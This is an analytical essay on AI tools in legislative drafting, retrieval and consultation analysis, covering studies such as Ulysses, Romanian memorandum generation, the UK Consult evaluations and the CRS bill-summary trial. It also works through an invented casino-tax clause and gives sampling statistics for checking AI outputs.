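In *Ulysses-RFSQ*, Vitório (2025) tested whether past feedback improves later searches. Real requests are confidential, so 54 consultants wrote 703 imitation requests. They graded the 12 bills the system found for each request as relevant, somewhat relevant or irrelevant, and graded all 12 for 609 requests. After Vitório removed a duplicate and ten requests with too few grades, 692 remained. Consultants graded only their own requests, so nobody knows how often two of them would have agreed.

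Vitório's method looks for earlier requests similar to the new one. A bill that consultants judged relevant to those requests gets a bonus, and in some versions of the method a bill they judged irrelevant gets a penalty. The adjustment is larger when the requests are more alike:

new score = old score + δ × tanh(sum of similarity × earlier score × relevance)

Here relevance is positive for a useful bill and negative for an irrelevant one. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so a bill with many past judgements can't gain without limit, and δ sets the overall weight of past judgements.

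Vitório measured the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the search results. If a request has two relevant bills and they come first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. On a larger set of the Chamber's own data, expert feedback raised the mean by between 0.04 and 0.08. In some cases this more than doubled it, so the mean in those cases must have started below 0.08 and was still below 0.16 after feedback.

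Researchers ran these tests on prepared data. Apolitical, a network for public servants, states in a case study written with AI assistance that nobody has measured or published gains in accuracy or efficiency from Ulysses. That claim is too broad, given the work of Albuquerque and Vitório, but it may be true of the system in daily use. For oversight, it would be more useful to measure how often Ulysses helps consultants find the right bill sooner, or find one they would otherwise have missed.

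### Where the law is thin or missing online

Brazil has a large body of digital law in a widely spoken language. Lucau and Voicu studied Romania, which has less digital law and a less widely spoken language. They took 15 legislative changes from the websites of the Romanian Senate and Chamber of Deputies, each with the official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six language models a description of each change and asked them to write the most likely memorandum in Romanian. They repeated this five times, producing 450 texts.

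An AI judge compared each text with the official memorandum and scored it from 1 to 5 on "closeness", an overall judgement, and "factual alignment", which concerns details such as statistics, institutions and references to laws.

| Model | Closeness | Factual alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 3.92 |
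| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Three models tied for the top closeness score, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was less factually accurate than the two GPT-5 models. Lucau and Voicu report that it found the right kinds of argument but filled them with invented article numbers, wrong dates and baseless institutional references. An official who judged these texts by their structure and vocabulary would probably have trusted them too much.

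The models did best on changes that implement EU directives or amend procedures, with an average closeness of 4.53. They did worst on unusual political proposals, for which they gave plausible reasons that had little to do with the real ones. A measure that reserved money for a particular religious institution, for example, averaged 3.93. Lucau and Voicu conclude that models invent reasoning where they have little training data.

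That explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of scores and did not measure what the training data contained. A simpler explanation is that the models had to guess the reasons for a measure, and a Romanian lawyer who knew nothing of the politics might also have guessed wrong. More training data would help only if someone had already written the reasons down.

The scores are also fairly unreliable. The judge never gave less than 3 and tended to score longer texts higher. The correlation between length and closeness was 0.56, and the top three models wrote about twice as much as the others. A separate automatic measure of similarity barely correlated with the judge's scores (−0.04). Fifteen proposals is a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. The study is best read as a warning about asking a model for political reasons that nobody has supplied. It didn't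 test whether a curated collection would have reduced the inventions.

Michelle Daley, president of the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, said in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) that many Caribbean laws are not systematically online. An AI tool that searches for them therefore has to work from news stories and opinion pieces that mention them. In the United Kingdom, she said, a tool can find the acts and produce a "fairly accurate" starting point, though it still needs checking.

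Daley's account is based on professional experience, not measurement, but the mechanism is easy to see. A newspaper may report the bill as the minister introduced it without mentioning the amendment that changed it. The region also has a chronic shortage of drafters, so the offices with the most to gain from AI may have the worst data for it. They could build their own collections by scanning and consolidating their acts, but this needs the same scarce lawyers. It may still be the best first investment, since an accurate online statute book helps judges, businesses and the public even if the AI tool proves useless.

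### Whether curated retrieval reduces fabrication

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of legal retrieval tools. The researchers put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which draw on those companies' professionally edited databases. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, which is a broader measure than fabrication. Hallucination rates ranged from 17 to 33 per cent across the tools, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without retrieval. The tests date from 2024, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the results show that a good legal database is not enough by itself to make answers reliable.

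*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students carried out six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many fabrications as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more. This is encouraging for retrieval, though the two products also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

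Both studies concern legal research and the work of practising lawyers, and neither involves drafting statutes. Evidence from parliaments is weaker still. Palmirani and colleagues describe retrieval at the European Parliament's archives and in CAMINAR, a set of tools at Chile's Chamber of Deputies for tasks from semantic search to regulatory impact assessment. They say retrieval is meant to make answers more accurate but give no error rates for either system.

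None of this isolates the effect of expert selection. To measure it, an office could give one model the same drafting questions under three conditions: without retrieval, with a general web search, and with a collection that its lawyers had checked. Other lawyers would then grade the answers without knowing which condition produced them. The test would be fairly cheap, and a parliament could use it to judge whether its own collection is worth the effort. Until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to expect a curated collection to reduce invented and outdated citations but not eliminate them. It will probably do less to reduce other errors in a draft, such as a wrong legal effect or a policy choice nobody made, because missing documents do not usually cause those errors.

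### Hidden influence and inherited bias

Careful selection also gives power to the people who select. If they leave out a minority report or a failed bill, a member who relies on the tool may never learn that the idea existed. With Vitório's method, this could happen without bad intent. When a consultant marks a bill as irrelevant to one request, the versions that use penalties rank it lower for similar requests from other members. Those members have no reason to suspect that an earlier judgement shaped the ranking they see.

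Palmirani and colleagues raise a related concern that a party group with better datasets could gain legislative influence unrelated to its share of the vote. A shared parliamentary collection reduces that inequality, but it makes the choices of the people who run it more important.

Legislative librarians and counsel have always chosen which precedents to show a member. If a parliament stopped selecting sources, the choice would fall to a search company or depend on what happens to be online. A parliament can instead make its selection visible by publishing the list of sources and the rules for excluding them, letting every party group propose additions, and showing users when past feedback has changed a ranking. Members should also be able to search the full archive without these ranking changes. These measures let people see how sources are selected and object if they disagree, though they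 don't make the selection neutral.

The other objection is that an accurate text of the law can contain an old injustice, even if the selectors are perfectly fair. Suppose a pension act from the 1950s, still in force, pays a survivor's pension to widows but not to widowers. A steward who checks the text against the gazette will rightly mark it as correct, and a model that drafts a new benefit may copy the distinction. Retrieval can strengthen this effect because it supplies the clause with a genuine citation to current law.

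Removing the act from the collection would make things worse, since counsel need to know what the law is before they can change it. It would be better to keep two collections. The first contains all the law in force, which the tool uses to check definitions, conflicts and references. The second contains a smaller set of provisions that experienced counsel recommend as models for new drafting, and the tool takes its wording only from these. The pension act belongs only in the first. Somebody still has to notice that the distinction between widows and widowers is unjust, since neither a database of valid law nor a high kappa will reveal that.

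## Checking a single AI-assisted draft

A model can write a bad clause from good sources, so someone still has to check what it produces. Reviewers can find most kinds of error in a draft, but usually only by comparing it with something else, such as the current statute book, a worked example or the ministry's instruction. Checking can therefore be counted on to reveal errors only when reviewers have something reliable to compare the draft with and make the comparison.

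### Six checks and who can do them

The checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What software can do | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every source and quotation exists | Look up each reference and match each quotation word for word | A drafter, if the source is real but deals with something else |
| Cross-references and definitions resolve | Follow each reference to the version in force on the right date, and list terms that have no definition | A drafter, if a definition exists but fits badly |
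| Each amending instruction fits the current text | Carry out the instruction and mark the changes | A drafter, if the software cannot place a change |
| The provision has the intended effect in sample cases | Calculate results once someone has turned the rule into a formula | A subject expert, who supplies the cases and the right answers |
| The provision agrees with other law | Search for related provisions | A drafter and a subject expert together |
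| The provision matches the policy instruction | Set the two side by side | The official responsible for the policy |

Ordinary software is enough to check references and amending instructions if its copy of the law is up to date. A language model can help with the other checks, but somebody then has to check the model's comparison too.

The order saves effort, because nobody can work out the effect of a clause whose main definition is missing. If a drafter rewrites the clause to correct its effect, the software checks need to run again, since the rewrite can introduce new faults.

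### An invented clause

Suppose the finance ministry wants online casinos to help pay for the treatment of gambling addiction. It sends this instruction:

> An online casino that gives money to an approved treatment charity may take half of the gift off its casino tax bill, up to €250,000 a year, starting with gifts in 2027.

An AI system returns a clause:

> (1) In calculating its casino tax for a year, an operator may deduct from its taxable revenue 50 per cent of any qualifying gift that it makes in that year.
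>
> (2) "Qualifying gift" has the same meaning as in section 31 of the Gambling Act 2009.
>
> (3) In section 8 of the Tax Administration Act, after "betting duty" insert "or casino tax".

The clause looks finished. The software confirms that the Gambling Act 2009 has a section 31, which defines gifts to treatment charities, and that the words "betting duty" appear in section 8 of the other act. A reviewer who checked only whether the sources were real would approve the clause.

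The first problem is that the software can't find a version of section 31 in force on 1 January 2027, because Parliament repealed the section in 2024 and put a new definition in a charities act. Changing the reference is easy, but a drafter should also read both definitions. The old one covered any charity that treated addiction, while the new one covers only charities that the health ministry has approved. The instruction refers to approval, so the new definition is the right one.

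The amending instruction in subsection (3) also fails, because "betting duty" appears twice in section 8, once in a list of taxes that carry interest when paid late and once in a list of taxes the authority can refund. Software can't determine which list the ministry meant, and the drafter may have to ask.

The most expensive mistake is the word "deduct", because the ministry wanted a credit. A deduction reduces the amount taxed, whereas a credit reduces the tax itself. To test the clause, a tax expert invents a casino with revenue of €10 million and a gift of €200,000, and works out the right answer before looking at the draft. If the tax rate is 10 per cent, the casino should owe €1 million less half the gift, or €900,000. Under the clause, its taxable revenue falls by €100,000, so it owes €990,000 and saves only €10,000 instead of €100,000.

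In general, if *g* is the gift and *r* the tax rate, the credit is worth *g*/2 and the deduction only *r* × *g*/2. Legislative counsel would probably recognise this mistake without doing the arithmetic, but a model could realistically make it. Wade Ballou, who led the US House Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a measure should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

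The expert next considers a small casino with revenue of €500,000 and the same gift. Its credit would be €100,000, but its tax bill is only €50,000. The state could pay the casino the remaining €50,000, let it use that amount next year, or let it lapse. The instruction doesn't settle which, so this is a policy choice for the minister. The question didn't arise under the mistaken deduction, because the casino would still have owed €40,000.

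The clause must also fit with the rest of the law. In this example, the corporate income tax act already lets companies deduct gifts to charity from their profits. The casino would get relief twice for the same €200,000, and at a corporate tax rate of 20 per cent the extra relief would be worth €40,000. The ministry may or may not want that. The clause does not mention the income tax act, but a search for provisions on charitable gifts should find it.

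Establishing that no other conflict exists is much harder. Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, describes a similar problem for US agencies in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. An agency lawyer can verify a model's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would find it much harder to verify that the rule is consistent with all relevant precedent. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model's output where checking it takes as much effort as doing the analysis. By this standard, a model's list of possible conflicts is useful because counsel can check each one, but a model's conclusion that there are no conflicts is of very little use.

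Finally, the official responsible for the policy goes through the instruction phrase by phrase and ticks off each element that appears in the draft. The limit of €250,000 is missing, so a large casino that gave €2 million could take €1 million off its tax. The official also notices that the instruction does not make clear whether the limit applies to the relief or to the gift. A casino that gave €400,000 would get €200,000 of relief in the first case and €125,000 in the second.

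### How the US House checks amending instructions

Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that an American bill may change existing law by removing and inserting particular words, replacing a whole provision, or directing that a provision "be amended so as to read" in a new way. Instructions about particular words make the change easier to identify, while a full restatement makes the result easier to see. A comparative print shows both by marking the omissions and insertions in the text of the current law.

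House committees have long had to include a comparative print when they report a bill that amends existing law. The House later extended the requirement to bills considered on the floor. *Comparative Prints* (Gullickson, 2018) quotes the rule, effective from 31 December 2017, that a searchable electronic print must be public before the House considers a bill that amends a statute.

The House's Comparative Print Suite automates much of this work. It uses a formal grammar of amending instructions to work out which provision a bill changes, what to remove and what to add. It then applies the instruction to the current text and marks the changes. For subsection (3) of the invented clause, software of this kind would find "betting duty" twice in section 8 and have no basis for choosing between the two.

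When the suite cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House's drafting office, told Politico that with this tool "there's no hallucinations". That is a reasonable description, because the software rearranges words from the bill and the statute and does not compose new ones, but it could still put them in the wrong place. The 90 per cent accuracy that Palmirani and colleagues reported would be much more reassuring if the other 10 per cent of cases always produced an error message.

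An error message helps here because it shows the drafter exactly where to look. A language model given the same instruction might insert the words at the first "betting duty" without flagging the second.

But a comparative print shows only how a bill would change the text of the law, so it would display the mistaken deduction just as it would the correct credit. Someone who works with the drafting office described a faulty definition to Politico, in which a bill defines "state" as the 50 states. That can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme. The print would show the definition, but a reader would have to think to ask whether a tribal nation qualifies.

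The Next Web describes errors in drafts the office received, so its account doesn't show how many remain after the office's lawyers have finished. The Next Web also says the office now spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them. Politico had found no bill written entirely by AI that was put to a vote in either chamber.

### What fluent text hides

A clumsy sentence in a human draft may show that the author was unsure of the policy or had not understood the existing act. Language models write the uncertain parts as smoothly as the rest, so a reviewer loses this clue.

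A drafter can recover some of the lost information by asking the model for the same clause several times. A model's answer depends partly on chance, and Ascher suggests that differences between answers can reveal uncertainty. If two drafts of the casino relief contained a deduction and another contained a credit, the drafter would know what to ask the ministry before doing any calculation. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts. For the casino clause, this would show whether the model had dropped the €250,000 limit or the prompt had never included it.

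Omissions are the hardest errors to see in a fluent draft because nothing on the page prompts a question. Besides the missing limit, the casino clause doesn't give a starting date for the relief or address gifts to a charity that the casino controls. A reviewer can look for gaps by comparing the draft with the instruction and similar acts, and a language model may also help.

The Jersey Legislative Drafting Office drafts laws for Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and legislation* describes experiments in which staff asked ChatGPT to draft an invented law on commercial baking. The staff found ChatGPT good at suggesting provisions that a drafter might not have thought of, but its drafting was "nowhere near rigorous enough for workable legislation". The office also considers language models unreliable at working out how a law applies to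 particular facts, especially when the answer depends on a definition or a cross-reference.

These weaknesses closely match the faults in the casino clause, but the office ran its drafting experiments in 2023 and May 2024, and newer models are very likely better at drafting and reasoning. The assessment is still useful as a guide to where reviewers should look, but not as an estimate of how often current models fail.

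Not every suggested provision is an improvement. The sponsor of Porto Alegre's water-meter law had not asked for the negligence exception either. A drafter who asks a model what is missing should refer each suggestion to the ministry and leave it out of the bill until someone there has decided whether to include it.

### New Zealand's explanatory notes

A plain-language explanation can also expose an error. An official who missed the error in "deduct from its taxable revenue" might well notice it in "a casino that gives €200,000 will pay €10,000 less tax".

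New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office limited its trial of AI-drafted explanatory notes to bills that amend an existing act. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries*, a case study written with AI assistance, reports that ordinary software first split the bill and the act into their parts, using the structured format in which the office already stores legislation. The model then wrote the summaries, and a drafter could edit them or ask for another version.

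The summaries were far more accurate when the model received a small section at a time than when it had to break down a whole bill. *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*, by Catalyst, the company that built the prototype, reports tests of models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Catalyst then fine-tuned a small model on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation.

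The larger models generally wrote better summaries, but their mistakes were harder to catch. Catalyst worried that people would trust these models too much, so its prototype let drafters compare several versions. A better model doesn't necessarily make review easier. If it makes half as many mistakes but reviewers notice a much smaller share of them, just as many could remain in the final text. The trial didn't measure whether this happened.

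Catalyst says that working clause by clause allowed the tool to process any type of legislation, which is a broad claim to base on a trial of amendment bills. The method may also hide drafting errors. A summary of subsection (1) of the casino clause could be accurate and still not show that the limit is missing, or that the definition in subsection (2) serves no purpose, so someone has to read the whole bill as well.

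Apolitical reports that nobody measured time savings or other outcomes. Andy Neale, the office's deputy chief executive for digital services, has suggested that halving the time it takes to write a note would count as success. The office published its findings and the prototype's code, so other drafting offices can measure these outcomes themselves.

The note works as a check only if it describes the clause and not the policy behind it. The New Zealand prototype took the right approach by working from the bill and the act it amended. If a model wrote the note from the ministry's instruction, the note would describe a credit even though the clause grants a deduction, and readers would wrongly believe the clause was correct.

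### Estonia's error and the human baseline

Drafts written by people contain errors too, and one in Estonia's gambling tax law was expensive. In December 2025 the Estonian parliament voted to lower the tax on remote gambling in steps from 6 to 4 per cent. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* explains that the provision for 2026 mentioned only "skill games" and left out games of chance, so online casinos owed no tax for the year. The provisions for later years covered both. A reader could have found the error by comparing one year's provision with the next.

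Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the work on the amendments, blamed finance ministry officials. In ERR News' *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, he says a ministry comment in September introduced the words "skill games", a correction in November removed them, and they were back in the version for the second reading. Finance minister Jürgen Ligi blamed parliament and said the bill had not gone through the usual approval rounds.

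People found the flaw first, although Stokel-Walker's article credits a citizen's AI tool with flagging it. Luukas Ilves, the tool's maker and a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, says in ModParl's *From Slip-Up to Solution* that he learned of the error from the news. SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos* reports that Aivar Kokk, a member of the parliament's finance committee, alerted the public broadcaster and said the issue had already come up in committee. Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online*, which relays a WIRED report, credits a gambling company's legal adviser with spotting the flaw first.

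Parliament passed a correction in February 2026. According to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*, the finance ministry estimated that the state could have collected €4 million in the first months of the year if the law had been right.

A fair test of AI-assisted drafting needs a baseline error rate for drafts that people write alone. This case doesn't provide one, because a single notorious mistake is weak evidence of how many ordinary bills contain an error. If Ligi is right about the missing approval rounds, the case may not even be typical of Estonian drafting.

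A drafting office could measure the baseline by taking recent drafts written with and without AI, on subjects of similar difficulty. The same lawyers would apply the same six checks to every draft, before and after the normal review, without knowing which ones involved AI. Counting corrective amendments would take less work, but it would miss every error that nobody has found yet.

### When a person drafts and AI checks

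Ilves's response to the error reverses the usual arrangement by having people write the law and AI look for mistakes. This clearly helps with policy choices, because the drafter has already worked through the questions that a finished AI draft might hide. If the AI misses an error, the bill is no worse than it was, as long as people still check it as carefully as before. Specific warnings are also usually quick to verify. For example, a drafter told that the provisions for 2026 and 2027 use different terms can compare them within a minute.

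Ilves gave Claude and Gemini the existing gambling law and the amendment, and asked whether they contained inconsistencies. He says both models found the problem immediately. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because he already knew there was an error and would recognise it in the answer. Neither ModParl nor ERR News' *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills* reports how many other inconsistencies the models listed. In a real review, someone who doesn't already know the error might have to pick it out from thirty warnings.

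He then built Apsakaleidja, or "Mistake Finder", in a few hours. It retrieves draft bills from the parliament's website and flags inconsistent terms, broken references, arithmetic errors, impossible dates, and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum. Officials have told Ilves that they used it to find and correct mistakes in bills they were working on. When ModParl described it, however, the tool read only the bills, not existing law. It might have flagged the mismatch between years in the gambling bill, but it could not have detected that the casino clause refers to a repealed section.

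Its risk ratings were also too broad to be much use. Assodigitale reports that the tool rated 102 of 112 bills as high risk, and Ilves admits that some of these warnings are "very pedantic". Suppose five of the 112 bills contained a serious error and the tool rated all five as high risk. A high-risk bill would have a 4.9 per cent chance of containing a serious error, compared with 4.5 per cent for a bill picked at random from the full list. The individual warnings could still be valuable, but the rating would hardly help an official decide which bill to read first.

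A much simpler tool might have caught the gambling error. If Tein's account is right, the words "skill games" disappeared in November and returned at the second reading, so a comparison of the two versions would have marked them as an insertion. The rule reproduced in BudgetCounsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* requires such a comparison when the text the US House is about to consider differs from the one a committee reported. Someone in Tallinn would still have had to read the marked words and ask why they had returned.

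## Regular checks on large numbers of outputs

One person can compare two versions of a bill in an afternoon, but officials who use AI to process 50,000 consultation responses cannot check every result that closely, so they read some and trust the rest. The safety argument therefore depends on its third premise, that people check enough outputs, often enough. Checking a good sample can satisfy this premise for sorted responses and routine summaries, where an occasional error does little harm, but not for text that will become law.

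### What a sample can show

Suppose a share *p* of a system's outputs contain an error, and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random. Each checked item is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 of them will find no errors about 36 per cent of the time.

| True error rate | Chance that 50 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
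|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, an error rate of roughly 3/*n* would still produce a sample of *n* outputs with no errors 5 per cent of the time. An office that finds no errors in 50 checks therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 6 per cent, and it would need 300 checks with no errors to lower that figure to 1 per cent.

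These figures hold only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise every error they read. If they notice only half, a 2 per cent error rate looks like 1 per cent, and the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error doubles to 299.

Sampling also leaves most errors in place. If 200 of 10,000 summaries are wrong, checking 149 summaries will find about three of the errors, and the other 197 will stay in use. This is acceptable when decisions depend on the overall pattern and a single mistake is easy to correct. For example, putting 2 per cent of responses under the wrong heading will not mislead a minister who wants to know the most common objections to the casino tax. Sampling can also be acceptable for routine summaries, as long as readers have the original to hand and nobody votes based on the summary alone.

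A bill is different because every clause binds the people it applies to. If each clause in a 60-clause bill independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 30 per cent. The tax authority will apply a faulty clause even if the other 59 are right, so someone has to check every clause.

### Consult and the water review

The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult, a tool for analysing consultation responses. Consult first proposes a list of themes for each question. The officials who run the consultation edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

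According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, sorting the responses to the water review cost £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. If 22 hours was the total staff time, the experts had about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000 responses, so they can only have checked a sample.

The task was also easier than it looks from the headline number. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four organised campaigns. Only 1,605 people or organisations used the official online form. One campaign sent 970 copies of a single template, which can be sorted without AI. The Commission considered these copies and another campaign's 3,176 responses separately, so it is unclear exactly how many of the 50,114 responses Consult handled.

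Water companies, regulators and environmental groups often sent long submissions that ignored the questionnaire. The Commission's policy experts analysed these individually. This division of labour was sensible because a long submission from a regulator is more likely than a campaign response to contain a point that changes the policy, and is harder to reduce to a theme.

### The comparison with human coders

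The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison is unfair to the experts because Consult had two chances to match. A tool that independently matched each group 55 per cent of the time would match at least one of them about 80 per cent of the time. The F1 scores are a better comparison. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so Consult still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

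The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) is the most detailed published test. It covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. In the first phase, two reviewers independently judged Consult's themes for each of 17,000 responses. They chose identical themes for 65 per cent of responses, with an F1 score of 0.710 between them. In the second phase, a single reviewer judged each of another 70,738 responses and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent, which gave an F1 of 0.816. The Incubator concludes that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other.

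That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response, and one reviewer adds C while the other adds D, Consult's F1 is 0.8 against each reviewer, but the reviewers' F1 against each other is only 0.67. Consult then looks more reliable than either reviewer, although both found a theme it had missed. People who lightly edit the same draft will usually stay closer to the draft than to each other. Experts also gave further feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the second phase may have been easier.

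The evaluation also covered responses from a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, its score against a single reviewer was about 0.86. The Incubator describes this as an improvement in Consult's performance, but clearer themes or a more lenient reviewer could have produced the same increase.

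The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which tested a similar tool, gives some idea of how much seeing the machine's answer affects reviewers. The tool's F1 was 0.75 when people had coded the responses without seeing its output, and 0.93 when they corrected that output. The two figures come from different sets of questions, so anchoring, a risk the department acknowledges, may explain only part of the gap. The department also found that, where two or more people had coded the same responses, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other.

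There is fairly good evidence that these tools sort responses about as well as people do, though the developers produced nearly all of it. The evidence is stronger for ranking themes than for sorting individual responses. In the benefits consultation, reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by half a place in the ranking on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. Makinson and colleagues (2025) report an F1 of 0.76 and almost identical rankings for an earlier Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

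After the Scottish test, the UK government said that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Officials would still review the themes and use a dashboard to see how the tool had sorted the responses. This is reasonable if officials only need to know which concerns are common, but riskier if they also need to find every important objection.

### Objections that only one person makes

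Scores for sorting do not measure whether the list of themes is complete. When the Department for Transport compared its tool with researchers who had worked independently, the tool found 124 of their 165 themes. In real consultations, officials therefore read a random sample of responses and add any themes the tool has missed, which takes one to five hours per 100 responses.

The formula for finding errors also gives the size of this sample. A reader needs to read 149 responses for a 95 per cent chance of meeting a theme that appears in 2 per cent of all responses. The department's general guidance is to read 100 to 200 responses when building a list of themes. With the same 95 per cent chance, 100 responses are enough to find a theme that appears in about 3 per cent of responses, and 200 are enough to find one that appears in about 1.5 per cent.

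But the outcome of a consultation on a law can depend on a point that only one person makes. If one tax lawyer among 50,000 respondents notices that the casino tax would breach a treaty, a random sample of 200 has a 0.4 per cent chance of including the lawyer's response. In the United States, a court could set aside an agency's rule if the agency overlooked a significant objection of this kind. The department's tool also searches for rare but important themes, called "golden insights". Officials review the list, which helps with the themes the tool finds but can't reveal any it missed.

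One solution is to oversample the responses where an error would matter most. Imagine 10,000 responses, 300 of which are long or technical. A random sample of 200 would contain about six of these. It would be better to read all 300 and then take a random 200 from the other 9,700. If the reviewers find 30 errors in the first group and four in the second, the error rates are 10 and 2 per cent. To estimate the overall rate, the office weights each group by its share of all responses:

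0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 2% = 2.24%

Simply dividing the 34 errors by the 500 checks would give 6.8 per cent, about three times too high.

Comparing error rates between groups can also show whether a tool serves some people worse than others. In the benefits consultation, Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for respondents who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not, so the Incubator found no sign of a problem.

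Checking outputs cannot make the number of responses a measure of public opinion, because respondents choose to take part and campaigns can submit the same view thousands of times. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin warned in Stokel-Walker's article that AI makes it easier to flood a consultation. In its guidance, the Department for Transport therefore prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

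### When a good result expires

A sample shows how a system performed at the time of the check. The supplier may later replace the model, officials may change the instructions, or parliament may change the law the system is supposed to explain. The Department for Transport had to rewrite and re-evaluate its prompts when it changed models during development. A change in the law can be harder to notice because the software stays the same. A tool that summarised gambling bills correctly in December could get them wrong in January if it still compares them with the old tax act.

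The material can also change. Officials began testing Consult before the benefits consultation closed, so later responses might have raised new issues. After the deadline, a reviewer checked another 200 responses to each of the 17 questions. The F1 score was 0.849, slightly higher than before, which was a good reason to go ahead with the full set.

Monthly checks alone are slow to find new errors. If an update on 1 January causes errors in 2 per cent of outputs and an office checks 50 outputs a month, it has a 64 per cent chance of finding an error by the end of January and a 95 per cent chance only by the end of March. It is therefore better to test right after any known change and to require suppliers to announce updates in advance.

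It is even harder to notice when a system that already makes some errors gets worse. If the error rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, a sample of 50 will contain two errors on average instead of one, and chance alone often produces a difference that small. Rerunning the office's test questions after each change makes new mistakes easier to spot. The office still needs fresh samples, because a fixed set of questions won't cover problems that arise from new laws or new kinds of response.

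### The Congressional Research Service trial

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of the US Congress, ran the best-known test of AI on routine legislative summaries. CRS summarises bills for members and the public and has a large backlog. Legis1, a congressional news and data service, counts more than 15,000 bills in the current Congress. In June 2026 the director of CRS, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had tested six models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026).

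Legis1 reports 3,000 AI summaries. If both counts are right, CRS produced about three summaries per bill, so the six models cannot all have summarised every bill.

A small sample is enough to reject a tool if at most 3 per cent of its summaries are acceptable. The chance that three or more out of ten will pass is below 0.3 per cent. Showing that a tool is good enough to use takes far more checks.

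The published accounts omit much of the information needed to judge AI summaries in general from this result, though it is often used that way. FedScoop, Legis1 and the Committee on House Administration do not name the six models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported in March of that year that CRS was developing five generative models for this purpose, so at least some of those tested were probably of that generation. CRS plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year, though these five are sometimes mentioned in connection with the earlier trial.

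It is also unclear how strict the marking was. A summary apparently had to meet all four standards, so one that overemphasised a minor provision may have failed along with one that misstated what the bill did. The accounts don't mention a blind comparison in which the same markers assessed summaries by CRS analysts. Without one, a 3 per cent pass rate could mean that the models performed very badly, or that many human first drafts would also have failed. The first seems more likely at such a low rate, but how far human summaries would have outscored the models is unknown.

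The figure is very likely too pessimistic for the models of late 2026. A single pass rate for two years of testing combines old models with newer ones and hides any improvement. CRS could resolve much of this by publishing the results for each model and date, with a few examples of failed summaries. Its planned 12-month test of the five commercial tools will be much more informative if it includes summaries written by analysts.

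CRS has turned to smaller tasks. Donfried told the committee that a tool could predict which bills will go to the House floor, so that analysts can summarise those first. Checking a sample of the predictions suits this task, because a wrong prediction may delay a summary but does not add a false statement to it.

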